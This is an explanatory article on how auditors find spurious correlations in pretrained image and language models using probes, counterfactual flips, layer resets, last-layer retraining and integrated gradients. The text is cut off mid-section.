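# Finding spurious correlations in a pretrained model with gradients, counterfactuals and the model's own explanations

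## What it means for a pretrained model to hold a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the data and the correct answer that exists without either affecting the other, so it can vanish when conditions change. For example, photographs of seagulls mostly show beaches. A program that learns to name birds from such photographs may rely on the beach, and it will then misidentify a seagull in a car park. Neural networks learn spurious correlations easily because training favours any pattern that predicts the answer, whatever the reason.

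A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through arithmetic that depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples with known answers through the network, measuring the error as a single number called the loss, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from a gradient, which is a list of rates of change. The parameter gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and an input gradient gives the rate at which an output score changes with each part of the input. The output score is usually the logit, the raw number the network gives each possible answer before converting these numbers into probabilities. With only two possible answers, a single logit is enough, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)),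 where p is the probability of one of the answers.

A pretrained model is a network that has already been through this process on a large dataset. An auditor keeps the model frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during the audit, but may train a small tool beside it, most commonly a linear probe. The network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, called internal representations. A concept (a feature that a person can name, such as "water background") may correspond to a direction or pattern in those lists. To predict whether the concept is present, the auditor fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. The same applies to language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word.

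### Association without effect

Ordinary prediction statistics can't distinguish a good association from a spurious one, since both lower the loss. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) make this point in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* and define spurious associations causally, as those due to confounding, such as a common cause, rather than to a direct or indirect causal effect. As a working test, they call a factor spuriously correlated with a label if intervening on the factor would not change whether the label applies, or vice versa. For example, moving a seagull to a car park would not change whether the label "seagull" applies. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from outside computing, the correlation between the tide and the amount of light at night. Raising the tide would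 not brighten the night, because the phase of the moon accounts for both.

For the birds, the common cause is the animal itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that a bird's characteristics cause both its surroundings and its label, so the two are correlated. In a dataset written to order by crowd workers, the common cause can be the instruction. A worker told to contradict a sentence tends to use "never", so the instruction leads to both the word and the label. Selection can also create a spurious correlation without a common cause. In *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), Kim, Kim and colleagues built one training set from only bright dogs and dark cats, so that brightness predicted the species perfectly within the set but hardly at all outside it.

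Other definitions count different correlations as spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of text classifiers, counts any pair of label and attribute as a spurious correlation if the attribute shifts the probability of the label in the training data. Taken literally, this makes "excellent" a spurious feature of film reviews, which is wrong because adding or removing the word can change a review's sentiment. The causal definition gets this case right, but whoever applies it must already know, or be prepared to argue, what causes what, because a model's weights don't reveal this. Even the direction of causation may be a modelling choice. For example, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) treats the labels as causes of the input, so spurious correlations come from a second label that is causally related to the one of interest.

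### A classifier with two features

A model can learn its training data well and still fail, as a small example shows. Suppose half the training examples are labeled +1 and half −1, and each has two features that also take the value +1 or −1. The core feature, such as the shape of a bird's feet, matches the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature, such as the background, matches it 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label.

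Under these assumptions the evidence from the two features adds up on the log-odds scale. A core value of +1 is four times as common among examples with label +1 as among the rest, so it contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A spurious value of +1 is nineteen times as common and contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The best possible logit for the label +1 is therefore

logit = 1.39 × core + 2.94 × spurious,

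and with enough data, training on the standard loss for classification arrives at these two weights. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the sign of the sum is always the sign of the spurious feature. The core feature can make the classifier more or less confident, but it never changes the verdict.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of examples | Logit in favour of the true label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
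| agrees with label | agrees with label | 76% | +4.33 | right |
| misleads | agrees with label | 19% | +1.56 | right |
| agrees with label | misleads | 4% | −1.56 | wrong |
| misleads | misleads | 1% | −4.33 | wrong |

The classifier is right 95% of the time, but it is always wrong on the 5% of examples where the spurious feature misleads. If conditions change and the background no longer predicts the label, its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier using only the core feature would score 80% in all three situations, so it would be the better choice whenever the background agreed with the label less than 80% of the time. Someone who looks only at accuracy on data like the training data would have no reason to prefer it.

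*Learning from Failure* (2020) calls an example bias-aligned if a rule based on the unintended feature gives the right answer, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one. To expose the difference, testers usually measure worst-group accuracy. They sort the examples into groups, commonly by label and spurious attribute together, and report the accuracy of the group where the model does worst. Here that figure is 0%. Real models are seldom so extreme, but their worst-group accuracy can be far below their average. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to detect toxic comments. It reached 92.6% accuracy on average but 59.0% in the worst of sixteen groups, which combined the two labels with eight identities that the comments mention.

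One training example in twenty already breaks the association between background and label, yet the small classifier's best weights still follow the background. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* treats such counterexamples as necessary for telling spurious features from stable ones, but they are not enough to make the classifier rely mainly on the stable one. The weights, 1.39 and 2.94, also don't show which feature is spurious. If the names of the two features were swapped, the same weights would describe a good classifier that relies mostly on the bird and partly on the background. Kaushik and colleagues found the same problem in linear models of film reviews, which gave high weight to "romantic" as a sign of a good review and to "horror" as a sign of a bad one. A reader can see that genre is not sentiment, but only by using knowledge that is not in the weights.

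There are two simple ways to measure how much the output depends on each feature. The first is the input gradient. The logit is a weighted sum, so its gradient with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, which is 1.39 for the core feature and 2.94 for the spurious one. The second is to flip the feature from −1 to +1 and measure the change in the logit. The feature moves by two units, so the logit changes by twice the weight, which is 2.77 for the core feature and 5.89 for the spurious one (from unrounded weights). The two methods give the same ranking and the same ratio because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the gradient exactly predicts the effect of a flip. In a deep network the slope varies with the input, and the two measurements can disagree.

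### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A model encodes a feature if someone can recover the feature from its internal representations, and it relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the output. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty of auditing arises because a model can encode a feature without relying on it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the middle value. A probe recovers i + j from the first value and k from the last without error, but overwriting both values with anything would leave the output unchanged. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations in larger networks can also encode linguistic properties that the task doesn't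 require.

Kim and colleagues use notation that helps separate encoding a bias from relying on it. In their notation, f(X) is the set of internal features that a network extracts from an input X, g(f(X)) is its final answer, and b(X) is the biasing attribute, such as colour. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Encoding corresponds to the mutual information between f(X) and b(X), and they describe a network as relying on the bias when the mutual information between g(f(X)) and b(X) is high. Because the answer is computed from the internal features, a network can rely on colour only if it encodes colour, but it may encode colour without relying on it.

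However, the formula for reliance measures association rather than effect. In the two-feature world, suppose a classifier uses only the core feature. Core and spurious features both follow the label, so they agree with each other 77% of the time (76% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong), and the classifier's answers therefore agree with the background 77% of the time. An auditor who only counted agreements would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the background. A linear probe can mislead in the same way. Fitted to a representation that holds only the core feature, it would predict the background with 77% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, lists this among the known failings of probes and gives the example of word frequency standing in for part of speech. It adds that a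 sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

A successful probe is at most evidence that the model encodes a property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the probe is trained separately, after the model, so its accuracy describes the representation but not what later layers do with it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the representation and checks whether predictions change, and it finds that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake, because a network may hold two copies of the same information and use only one. If the probe reads the unused copy, an edit guided by the probe won't change the output, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) examines such a case and counts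 part of a representation as used if the output has a non-zero gradient with respect to it.

Likewise, a model may not rely on a correlation in its training data. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" raises the odds that a pair is labelled a contradiction by a factor of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this doesn't settle whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. They selected ten surface features strongly associated with a label, had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the feature but keep the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's probabilities. BERT relied on nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on one combination ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second), even though its odds ratio was 10.01.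 Both models are small by present standards, and the counts are not exact because a rewrite can never hold everything else in the sentence fixed. Still, it would be hard to explain the difference between the models by the training pairs alone, since both were trained on the same ones.

### The auditor's question and the access it takes

An auditor of a finished model wants to know whether it relies on a feature whose association with the answer is spurious. This depends on whether the model's output changes when the feature does, which is a question about the model, and whether the right answer would change too, which is a question about the world. Testing the model can answer only the first question, and how well it does so depends on what the auditor can access. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi et al., 2023) sorts measures of social bias by whether they use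 internal embeddings, probabilities or generated text, and much the same division applies to measures of spurious correlations in general.

An auditor who has the weights can compute gradients, fit probes to the internal representations, or read the weights directly. In the two-feature classifier, reading the weights means looking up 1.39 and 2.94. Real networks spread what they have learned over a great many weights, so the auditor can't simply look up the weight for "background".

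An auditor needs only the model's output probabilities to test a feature by flipping it. Suppose both features are +1 and the classifier gives the label +1 a probability of 0.987. Flipping the background lowers the probability to 0.174. This is a change of 5.89 in the logit, from which the auditor can calculate the background's weight. But with output probabilities alone, the auditor may miss a feature that nobody thought to flip. Ravuru and Srivastava's measurements use flips of this type.

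With text only, the auditor sees just the classifier's predicted label. Flipping the background reverses the label every time, which is enough to show that the classifier relies on it. Flipping the core feature never reverses the label, so that feature appears to have no effect, although it has a weight of 1.39 and changes the classifier's confidence considerably. The auditor can also ask a model to explain itself. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) study language models prompted to explain their own outputs by producing a counterfactual. This needs no gradients, but the explanation is itself a model output, so the auditor has to test whether it describes the computation correctly.

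### In what sense the audit is self-reflective

Some of the literature calls this kind of work self-reflective. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for work on models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there, such as a dining table next to a real chair. The researchers observe that pretrained models of this type encode the regularities of their training data, including spurious correlations, and that gradients or counterfactual decodings can probe these without changing the weights, "enabling self-reflective bias interpretation". Counterfactual decoding means generating the output the model would have given under a changed condition. Their own method uses gradients of the logits with respect to image and text tokens, and they acknowledge that it works only where those gradients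 are available.

The word "self" is fair in that the evidence comes from the audited model's gradients, generations or statements about itself. It does not imply that the model examines or understands anything. The auditor calculates the gradients using the model's weights, and even a fluent self-explanation is only text until someone has checked it against the model's behaviour.

"Self-reflection" is not the name of an established technique either. Wang and colleagues support their remark with two references. The first, *Bias in Large Language Models* by Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), is a survey that covers the evaluation of data, models and outputs. The second, the work of Kim and colleagues on coloured digits and bright dogs, is a training method that changes the weights so that the network stops encoding the bias, so it is not an audit of a frozen model. Other papers use the term differently.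 In *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a network that scores the importance of each connection in a graph and feed the scores back into it for another round of scoring. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a separate program forms a hypothesis about which attribute an image model relies on, generates pictures with and without that attribute, and revises the hypothesis when the model's scores do not fit.

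## How training stores correlations and where in the network they sit

Gradient descent, the step-by-step process that sets a network's weights, learns some predictive features long before others. A spurious feature learned early can still influence the model after training ends. Researchers have looked for such features in single neurons, groups of adjacent layers and the final layer, mostly in small or open models.

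### Why shortcuts come early

All inputs pass through the same weights, so a training step that corrects the output on one photograph also changes the output on others. The neural tangent kernel measures this side effect for any pair of inputs. It is the dot product of their gradients, where each gradient is that of the output (rather than the loss) with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that raises the output on one photograph also raises it on the other. Beach photographs have a lot in common, so correcting the output on one seagull at the beach helps with other seagulls at the beach much more than with a seagull in a car park.

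Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the kernel to work out which features come first. For a given training set, the kernel is a square table with a row and a column for each example. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples that the table stretches without changing their shape, and the eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. In an infinitely wide network the table stays the same throughout training. If the loss is the squared error, the error left along a pattern after time t is then

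remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. A pattern with five times the eigenvalue takes a fifth of the time to learn.

The theory covers linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between their layers, and data that falls into clusters, each a round Gaussian cloud. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for cluster k and the size of the weight it has in the trained network are

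λ_k = σ² + π_k m_k² and w_k = π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose landbirds on land and waterbirds on water each make up 47.5% of the photographs, the two mismatched combinations make up 2.5% each, and every cluster centre is at distance 1. With a within-cluster variance of 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.575 for a large cluster and 0.125 for a small one. The network learns the large cluster 4.6 times as fast, and the final weights are 0.83 and 0.20. With a variance of 0.001, it learns the large cluster 18 times as fast, but the final weights are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. Imbalance is therefore enough to make the network learn the shortcut faster, but the shortcut's lasting influence also depends on the scatter within the clusters. Lim and colleagues saw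 the same dependence on scatter in small nonlinear networks trained on two-dimensional data.

A waterbird on land shares its background with the landbirds, so real photographs don't meet the right-angle assumption. This overlap makes the problem worse because the direction that separates the two clusters has a small eigenvalue, so the network is slow to learn the distinction it needs.

An earlier explanation for why networks favour large clusters was that the standard classification loss keeps falling as the network pushes examples further from the decision boundary, even after it has classified them correctly. Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those of a network trained on squared error, which still favours the large clusters, so the push for a wide margin can't be the only cause.

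The evidence from realistic networks is less clear. Much of it uses Waterbirds, a benchmark in which researchers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a small image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and nearly all the blond people are women. On both datasets, a shortcut labelling of the images aligned more closely with the kernel's high-eigenvalue patterns than the true labels did. However, they had chosen the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's predictions, and a network's kernel can shift during training towards whatever it is learning, so some of the alignment may be a result of the network learning the shortcut rather than the cause. In a cleaner test on handwritten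 digits with a patch added in the corner, enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels increased the alignment.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor cannot infer a shortcut's final influence from the eigenvalues, because moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

### Word co-occurrence and facts in different layers

Language models learn this kind of easy regularity from plain statements of fact. A model can complete "The capital of France is" correctly just because "Paris" often appears near "capital" and "France". Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, mention earlier findings that models may give Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often occur together. Their own experiment separates reliance on co-occurrence from knowledge of the fact.

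The researchers invented countries, cities and the animals the cities are famous for, so that no pretrained model could know the answers. They then wrote two kinds of training text. The plain text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The indirect text removed the correlation between the names. For example, a passage might give each of three cities a colour and add that the country's capital has the same colour as one of them. All three cities then appear equally often with the country, so a model can identify the capital only from the meaning of the passage.

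After fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) on the plain text, LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B strongly preferred the right city to a wrong one. But they gave the right city almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". The logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities was at most 0.003, compared with 1.6 to 3.4 after training on the indirect text. The models trained on plain text also answered direct questions perfectly but often failed when they had to combine two facts, such as naming the animal a country's capital is famous for. On these questions the 8B model scored 38.8% after training on the plain text and 92.5% after training on the indirect text. The larger 70B model did no better, scoring 35.0% and 91.2%.

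To locate the two kinds of learning, Zhang and colleagues reset the weights to their values before fine-tuning, one layer after another, first from the input upwards and then from the output downwards. In models trained on the plain text, answering direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. In models trained on the indirect text, it depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. Answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third whichever text the model was trained on.

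This suggests a repair that also tests the claim. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on the plain text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and fine-tuned it again on the same text. Its multiple-choice score rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. They attribute the gain to the reset because, in their account, learning co-occurrences had already brought the loss as low as it could go, leaving no gradient for learning the facts. But when they trained only the lowest third from the start, the score was 51.2%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to the model storing the co-occurrences in the lower layers instead. If so, the model stores co-occurrences in the middle layers when training can change every layer, but other layers can hold them too. The experiments cover only facts added by fine-tuning, so they don't establish where a model keeps the co-occurrences it learned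 in pretraining.

### A few channels that hold exceptions

The Waterbirds training set also includes some waterbirds on land and some landbirds on water. A network can classify these correctly by recognising the bird or by memorising the individual photographs. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for memorisation in ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, which they then trained on Waterbirds. They ranked its channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern across the image) by the size of their weights or of the loss gradient for a group of photographs. Then they set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured accuracy on the training photographs again.

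Removing channels with large gradients changed accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in the two mismatched groups, but by no more than 2.15 points in the two matched groups. Replacing the channels' weights with small random numbers had a similar effect, while adding a little noise to the existing weights had a much smaller effect. On CelebA, zeroing one channel changed accuracy by 10.24 points in the minority group and by at most 4.85 points in any other group.

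If the channels store individual photographs, removing them should hurt accuracy on the training photographs more than on new ones. For the three channels with the largest weights, You and colleagues report both figures:

| Group | Training accuracy before | Change in training accuracy (points) | Test accuracy before | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.34% | 0.94 | 96.98% | 1.77 |
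| Landbird on water | 47.83% | 1.63 | 35.68% | 2.17 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.64% | 10.72 | 56.98% | 0.31 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.63% | 0.28 | 96.26% | 0.16 |

Waterbirds on land fit the memorisation account very well, but landbirds on water don't, since their test accuracy changed slightly more than their training accuracy. With only one channel removed, landbirds on water fit too, with changes of 4.90 points in training and 0.89 in test. These changes can also come from very few photographs. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, so a change of 10.72 points is six photographs.

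These channels matter most for photographs that break the link between bird and background. If the account by You and colleagues is right, the channels store exceptions to the correlation, so deleting them would remove the exceptions and leave the network's reliance on the background in place. Their description of the channels as the place where the network memorises spurious correlations is easy to misread as meaning that the channels store the correlation itself. The researchers searched each layer separately and found such channels in several layers, including early ones.

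They also fine-tuned the network to produce similar internal representations with and without its most critical 0.01% of neurons. This raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9% in ResNet-50, and from 52.7% to 76.5% in ViT-Small, an image model that uses the same transformer design as language models. The gain is only indirect evidence about memorisation, because the procedure adds a new loss as well as the pruning. The gain also depends on the settings. With ten rounds of fine-tuning instead of twenty, ResNet-50 ended at 55.0%, below its starting accuracy.

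### Backgrounds in frozen representations and the last layer

A pretrained model can already encode the features a shortcut uses before anyone trains it on a biased task. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze three pretrained image models, ResNet-50, RegNetY and DINOv2, and fitted only a linear classifier to each model's representation, the list of numbers it produces for a photograph. With ResNet-50, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 60.2% when fitted to the ordinary Waterbirds data and 82.9% when fitted to photographs with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. The representation was the same in both cases and encodes both bird and background. The data used to fit the classifier determine how much it relies on each.

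Darbinyan and colleagues then tried to remove the background from the representation. They used gradients to score each of ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers by whether it responded more to the bird or to its surroundings, and kept the 100 that responded most to the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose to 67.7%, still far below 82.9%. The same method made DINOv2's results worse, probably because its individual numbers mix bird and background. A linear transformation separated the two better. The researchers trained it to put what predicts the bird in one set of numbers and what predicts the background in another. A classifier using the first set reached 78.7% on ResNet-50, and 81.7% after further filtering. An auditor who searches one neuron at a time may therefore miss a feature that a linear probe would find. The study is a short workshop paper on a single dataset.

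The better-known result of this kind came a year earlier, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took networks that had already learned the shortcut and replaced the last layer, which turns the final representation into a prediction. They trained the new layer on a small set of examples in which the correlation did not hold, and kept all the other layers frozen. This often matched the best methods designed to prevent shortcuts.

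*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) examines whether training methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious correlations improve a network's features or mainly change how it weights them. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, which rose to 91.1% with a new last layer. A ResNet-50 trained to minimise the loss of the worst group started at 90.6% and had 90% with a new last layer. If worst-group training had taught the network better features, it should have kept its lead, so it evidently helped mainly by weighting the existing features better. The researchers found much the same across six datasets, including with BERT for text and DenseNet-121 for chest X-rays, where the shortcut is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

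The two-feature classifier had weights of 1.39 for the core feature and 2.94 for the background. Refitting it on data where the background agrees with the label only half the time reduces the background weight to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and leaves the core weight at 1.39. This raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80% without the classifier learning anything new about birds.

That can't be the whole explanation, however, because *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* notes that refitting improves worst-group accuracy even when the examples used for it are an imbalanced subset of the training data. The researchers suspected that holding these examples back from the initial training counteracts neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the representations of each class bunch together, but their experiments did not support this.

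### Sentence shapes and languages as shortcuts

Two experiments on language models provide more evidence about which shortcut a model uses than about where it stores it. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies links between a sentence's grammatical pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech, and its subject domain. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same pattern.

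Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral, such as "X is associated with Y", so swapping patterns should not have changed the answer, but scores fell when a fact appeared in a pattern from another domain. The 13B model dropped from 0.94 with the pattern it had learned to 0.40, the 7B model from 0.92 to 0.51, and the 1B model from 0.93 to 0.42. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, and the 13B model still scored 0.93.

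The finding is narrower than the opening example suggests. When random words filled the right grammatical pattern, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the three models scored only 0.13 to 0.24, so meaning still mattered a lot. The wording in the training data was also neutral, so the grammatical pattern was often the best clue to which fact a question was about, and learning the shortcut helped the models fit that data.

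Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned. On tweets labelled by sentiment, with key words in the instructions replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with in-domain instructions and 0.48 with out-of-domain ones. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions. These drops are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results. An instruction counted as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so in-domain scores would tend to be higher even for a model that had learned no link between grammar and subject. Also, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the data in question, and the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative.

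In an informal 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. The text's language and its type (code or prose) each predicted the label perfectly, so nothing in the training data favoured either. When given Spanish prose or English code, the model sorted by language.

The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, ranging from capital letters to lying, and gave each feature a strength score. The difference between two scores predicts how strongly a classifier will favor one feature over the other, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. For pairs not used to calculate the scores, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favor 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes. Lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among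 the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn another feature that happened to accompany them.

For a probe, the reason is mostly geometry. Let a be the average change in the internal representation when the language switches from English to Spanish, and b the change when prose becomes code. The training classes differ by a + b, and a simple probe measures how far an input lies in that direction. Relative to the midpoint, Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2, so its score is

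(a − b)·(a + b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2,

which is positive whenever the language moves the representation more. This fits the neural tangent kernel account, in which features with a bigger footprint in the input have larger eigenvalues. It explains fine-tuned models less well. Their strengths and the probe's agree only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63), so an auditor can't rely on a probe to predict which shortcut fine-tuning will pick up. The researchers had an AI system run most of the experiments and thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, though they put about 80% on the overall story.

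### Few neurons, middle layers or the last layer

Read quickly, these studies disagree about where a spurious correlation sits. But they tested different models and, more importantly, changed or measured different things.

| Work | Models | What the researchers did | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Linear networks in theory; small nonlinear networks and ResNet-18 in tests | Worked out the order in which training learns features | No one place, since the kernel sums over all weights |
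| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 7B | Undid fine-tuning layer by layer | Middle layers for co-occurrence, lowest third for facts |
| You and colleagues | ResNet-50; ViT-Small in the fine-tuning test only | Zeroed or reset a few channels | A few channels in several layers, for exceptions |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | ResNet-50, RegNetY, DINOv2 | Removed parts of a frozen representation | Mixed with useful features in the final representation |
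| Izmailov and colleagues | Mainly ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BERT | Refitted the last layer | The weighting of features in the last layer |
| Shaib and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B to 13B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Maverick | Changed the prompts | Not examined |
| Spanish code against English prose | Mainly Qwen3-1.7B | Set features against each other | Not examined for fine-tuned models |

Most of the apparent conflict goes away if we distinguish encoding a feature from relying on it. An image classifier relies on the background only if its earlier layers encode it and its last layer gives it weight. Refitting the last layer removes much of the reliance without changing the encoding, so its success doesn't show that the last layer stores the background. Zhang and colleagues instead study which changes a language model needs in order to repeat what fine-tuning taught it. None of these results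 shows that refitting such a model's last layer would turn a learned co-occurrence into knowledge of a fact.

You et al. and Izmailov et al. both studied ResNet-50 on Waterbirds but disagree about why accuracy is poor on mismatched photographs. You et al. attribute it to memorisation in a few channels, whereas Izmailov et al. attribute it to how the last layer weights features. The evidence from refitting the last layer is stronger, because refitting leaves every earlier channel unchanged, including any that memorise exceptions, and still brings worst-group accuracy to 91.1%. Memorisation may well occur, but it doesn't stop the network from learning features that work on new photographs. However, the two studies trained their networks separately, and neither measured the critical channels before and after refitting.

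An auditor who has only the finished weights could not repeat most of these experiments. Resetting layers requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, finding the critical channels requires training photographs sorted into groups, and refitting the last layer requires labelled examples that break the correlation. Other ways of searching the weights include training an encoder on parameter gradients and comparing the weights with named concepts.

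## Tracing a prediction back to input features with gradients

An auditor with a finished model and a few photographs can try to work out which parts of a photograph a single prediction depended on. Feature attribution methods do this by giving every part of the input a score, and many of them use input gradients. These methods are quick to run and their heat maps look convincing, but they are better at confirming a suspicion about a particular feature than at revealing a feature nobody suspected.

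### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

To compute an input gradient, the auditor runs an image through the frozen model and chooses a class. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, then works backwards from the logit f(x) for that class and gives one slope for each number in the input:

gradient for feature j = ∂f(x)/∂x_j.

In a photograph the features are pixels, and the auditor can display the sizes of the slopes as a heat map. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so the auditor combines the slopes for those numbers into one score per token.

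A slope describes only small changes, and this can hide a feature that the model depends on. A standard example is the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x is the amount of water in a photograph and f(x) is the score for "waterbird". The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 however much more water there is. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that water doesn't matter, yet removing all the water would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this function to show that multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, fails in the same way, since 2 × 0 is still 0.

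Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The auditor chooses a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method then adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα,

where α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a program replaces the integral with the average gradient at perhaps 20 points along the line. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output.

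The match occurs because integrated gradients satisfy a rule called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(b). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the auditor can therefore read each attribution as a part of the change in the output. Integrated gradients also satisfy the sensitivity rule, which the plain gradient breaks. This rule requires that if changing one feature from its baseline value changes the output, that feature receives a non-zero score.

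Another rule, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with two networks,

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which always agree. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both output 1, and with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the layers by rules of their own, give the two networks different attributions. Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, breaks the sensitivity rule in this example. It always gives x₂ a score of zero, although x₂ can lower the output.

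### Planted correlations and an auditor who doesn't know about them

A method can satisfy these rules and still fail to reveal a spurious correlation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting correlations in the training data. They trained a six-layer network and a ResNet-50 on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, adding a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

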